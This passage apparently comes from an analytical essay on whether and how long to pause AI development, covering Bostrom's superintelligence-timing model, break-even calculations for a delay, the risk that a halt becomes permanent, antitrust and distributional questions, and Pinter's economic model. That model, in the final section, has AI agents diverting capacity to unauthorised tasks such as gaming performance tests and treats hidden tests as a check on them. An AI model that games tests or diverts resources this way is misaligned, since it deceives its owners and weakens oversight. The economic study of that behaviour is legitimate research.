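The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, puts those lives at the centre. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. People could then expect to live another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as:

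(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Waiting is also possible, and the risk may fall in the meantime. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, it falls by a fixed share each year. People should wait until another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than that year's ordinary deaths would cost. The best delay is:

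(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, the model favours launching at once. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 10% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
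|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |

The short delays depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate, which has to be 2.5% a year to give people an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Most people are young and would very probably survive a five-year wait. With 0.8% in the formula, the best delay for a 10% risk that falls by a fifth each year grows from five weeks to about five years.

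Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because most of those 1,400 years are far off. Expecting a much better life after the launch shortens the delay. He also thinks safety research will go fastest once a finished system exists, because researchers can then test it. He therefore recommends moving quickly until developers can build superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before wide use.

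The blog Planned Obsolescence agreed in 2023 that the most important pause comes just before a model that could replace humans entirely. But it also argued for slowing down immediately, because existing models gave researchers plenty to study and 20 years of preparation would be much better than five. Another drawback of a late pause is that a finished model is far harder to control than a training run, because running it takes so few chips.

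Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss than a few years' delay. He also doubts that most people would take anything like a 95% risk of death for a chance to live to 1,000, and thinks developers should get the consent of a solid majority of humanity before going ahead. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he doesn't believe only existing people count. He considers that perspective one part of a fuller view, and worth working out separately.

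Bostrom's paper is therefore best read as an answer to people who say we would lose nothing by halting AI progress. It doesn't show that governments should let developers move as fast as they can, and Bostrom says it supports no particular policy by itself.

Results in this field can also be fragile. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) added the option of a pause to Jones's model. Houlden later found an error in his code, and the corrected version supports a pause in some cases where the original did not.

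### A break-even calculation

Suppose that AI development has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it continues now, and that a five-year delay would lower this chance. Continuing gives people a 90% chance of AI's future benefits. Waiting gives them a better chance, but the benefits arrive five years later and count for less, by a factor of e^(−5*r*) at a discount rate of *r* a year. Delay pays if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than:

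(1 − 0.10) × (e^(5*r*) − 1)

At a discount rate of 2%, a five-year delay would have to remove nearly all of the risk to be worthwhile, a cut of about 9.5 percentage points. At 0.5%, it would have to cut the risk by about 2.3 points. If the initial risk were only 5%, a five-year delay could not be worthwhile at the 2% rate, because waiting alone would reduce the value of the benefits by more than 9%.

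This counts only the loss of AI's future benefits. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy everything else people value, including their present lives and the AI they already use. A delay postpones none of that, so including it means a smaller cut in risk would make a delay worthwhile. The table gives the smallest cut, in percentage points, that would justify the delay.

| Discount rate | AI's future benefits only | Everything else worth as much | Everything else worth three times as much |
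|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

If safety work reduced a 10% risk by a fifth each year, the risk would be 3.3% after five years. That 6.7-point drop would justify the delay in every case except the first. But nobody knows how fast the risk would fall, and if researchers learned nothing during the delay, it would only postpone the benefits.

People who expect better AI to end ageing will think its future benefits far outweigh everything else and will look at the first column, while those who expect somewhat faster growth and a few new drugs will look at the last. Much of the disagreement about a halt comes from these different expectations, and evidence about today's models can do little to settle it.

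### How a temporary halt could become permanent

These calculations assume that development resumes after five years. Activity resumed after some earlier moratoriums but not others. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, then resumed them once they had agreed on safety rules. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its nuclear policy in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and eventually closed all its reactors.

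Bostrom describes how a halt might drag on even if everyone meant to end it. A launch may always look too frightening when the day comes, just as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another decade. He worries most about a worldwide ban because development couldn't continue anywhere else, whereas a pause by one leading company ends when a rival catches up.

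The conditions for ending a halt can also be very demanding. Elmore and De Simone, of the campaign group PauseAI US, list several that might have to be met before anyone considers building superintelligence, including trustworthy national and global institutions, a broad consensus such as a worldwide referendum, and a cultural shift towards deeper thinking about the future. They worry, with good reason, that even an AI that shared human goals might leave people dependent on it for every big decision. But nobody could be sure when a cultural shift had happened, so a halt on these terms could easily last for generations.

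Even a small chance that a halt becomes permanent greatly increases the cut in risk needed to justify it. If the five-year halt has a 5% chance of never ending, the required cut rises from 2.3 percentage points to 7.1, at a discount rate of 0.5% and counting only AI's future benefits. If everything else people value is worth as much as those benefits, the required cut rises less, from 1.1 points to 3.3, because people would keep everything else under a permanent halt.

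Campaigners for a halt can reply that humanity could still choose to develop AI after even a very long halt, but not after extinction. That is true, but it won't help people who die before the halt ends. Governments could reduce the risk of a halt lasting too long by making it expire unless they vote to renew it. They would also need to raise the limits in steps, so that the expiry date didn't set off a rush.

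Bostrom points out that if governments pause too early and nothing happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another later, when they need it.

### Who would gain and who would pay

A halt could strengthen the leading AI companies. NPR, the US public radio network, quotes Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objects that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would favour the few developers that already have the most compute, money and customers. Perplexity, another smaller company, said people should be sceptical whenever a firm asks for regulation that protects its own market position. Both companies have an obvious interest in making these arguments because they compete with the leaders, but they may still be right.

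A fixed ceiling on AI capability tends to shrink the leader's advantage, unlike a rule that makes every company stop where it is. The 2023 letter asked developers not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4, and Planned Obsolescence noted that hardly anyone except OpenAI could have trained such a model within six months, so rivals would have had time to catch up. The leader's advantage is particularly likely to shrink as better methods make the ceiling cheaper to reach.

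In September 2026, consumers filed an antitrust suit in a US federal court against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging private coordination. When NPR reported on the case about a week later, no court had tested the claims. The consumers will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and NPR notes that the executives who backed a slowdown had different ideas about how to do it. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models in November, which doesn't help the consumers' case.

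US antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation, but not agree to limit competition. Companies that want to slow down together would face less legal risk if a government set the limits. The government could also protect customers, such as by letting smaller firms build up to the same limits and by setting rules on prices and access.

Poorer people might have more to lose from a halt than rich ones. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, Jones's formula values a year of life at six times yearly consumption for an average American, but someone who consumes half as much would value it at only two and a half times their own yearly consumption. If AI offered 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American should refuse and the poorer person should accept. Bostrom similarly argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence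 sooner, and that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should accept shorter delays.

Both arguments assume that the gains would reach these people. A farmer in Malawi gains little from growth in the United States unless some of it reaches her, whereas human extinction would kill her. She could also benefit a good deal from today's models, which a halt might make cheaper.

She also has no say in the decision. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that developers who care only about their own survival would accept larger risks than would be right for humanity. Giving them better safety techniques might therefore just encourage them to launch sooner.

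### When less AI makes people better off

A halt limits how capable AI models become. Governments could also limit how much firms use AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), published in November, examines limits on use with an economic model. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but the paper gives his own views.

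In the model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity *A* between useful work and an amount *b* that it diverts to something its owner doesn't want, such as gaming a performance test. It chooses *b* to maximise:

*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Π is the firm's profit from the useful work, *f* is the agent's reward for the unauthorised task, and *m* is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely, and *m* falls.

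Prices restrain the agents to some extent. When they divert capacity, firms hire fewer workers and wages fall. Useful work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. But the risk of disaster has the opposite effect, because it lowers expected profits without lowering the reward for gaming a test. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy could settle with agents diverting either 3% or 87% of their capacity, depending on how much diversion they expect from one another.

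Firms in this model buy too much AI. If they all expand at once, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and agents divert more. That also makes a disaster more likely. No single firm takes these effects into account, since its own purchases hardly change them. Pinter shows that a small cut by all firms together would make people better off. In his numerical example, the best amount of AI is about 14% below what firms would choose, and cutting much further would do harm. This supports a modest limit but not switching most AI off.

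The result depends on several assumptions. If a disaster reduced the agents' rewards as much as it reduced profits, the risk of one would no longer encourage them to divert more, but firms would still ignore the risk they impose on each other. If the feedback between risk and diversion is strong enough, a small increase in AI raises welfare instead.

Adding a second industry can also reverse the conclusion. If firms that make electronic devices install more AI, they produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so the agents in software firms have more reason to do useful work. Pinter varied the strength of the agents' rewards in 27 ways, and a small expansion of one of the two industries raised welfare in 25 of them. A small charge on AI capacity in both industries raised welfare in all 27. But the gain was tiny in his main example, where a charge of 10% of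 the cost of installing more capacity was worth a 0.047% rise in consumption.

To get realistic numbers, Pinter asked four large language models for estimates. The central estimates implied that agents divert little capacity and that the risk of disaster adds little to it. He calls the exercise exploratory, and an AI model's estimate of how AI agents behave is weak evidence.

Pinter's model holds the agents' capability fixed, so it can't show whether to stop developing better AI models would raise welfare. It is still relevant if companies respond to a halt by moving chips from research to serving customers, because firms would then use more of the existing AI models and agents might divert more capacity in total. Pinter finds that shifting some spending from AI capacity to checks on the agents, such as hidden tests, raises welfare. Companies that saved money on research during a halt could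 pay for these checks.
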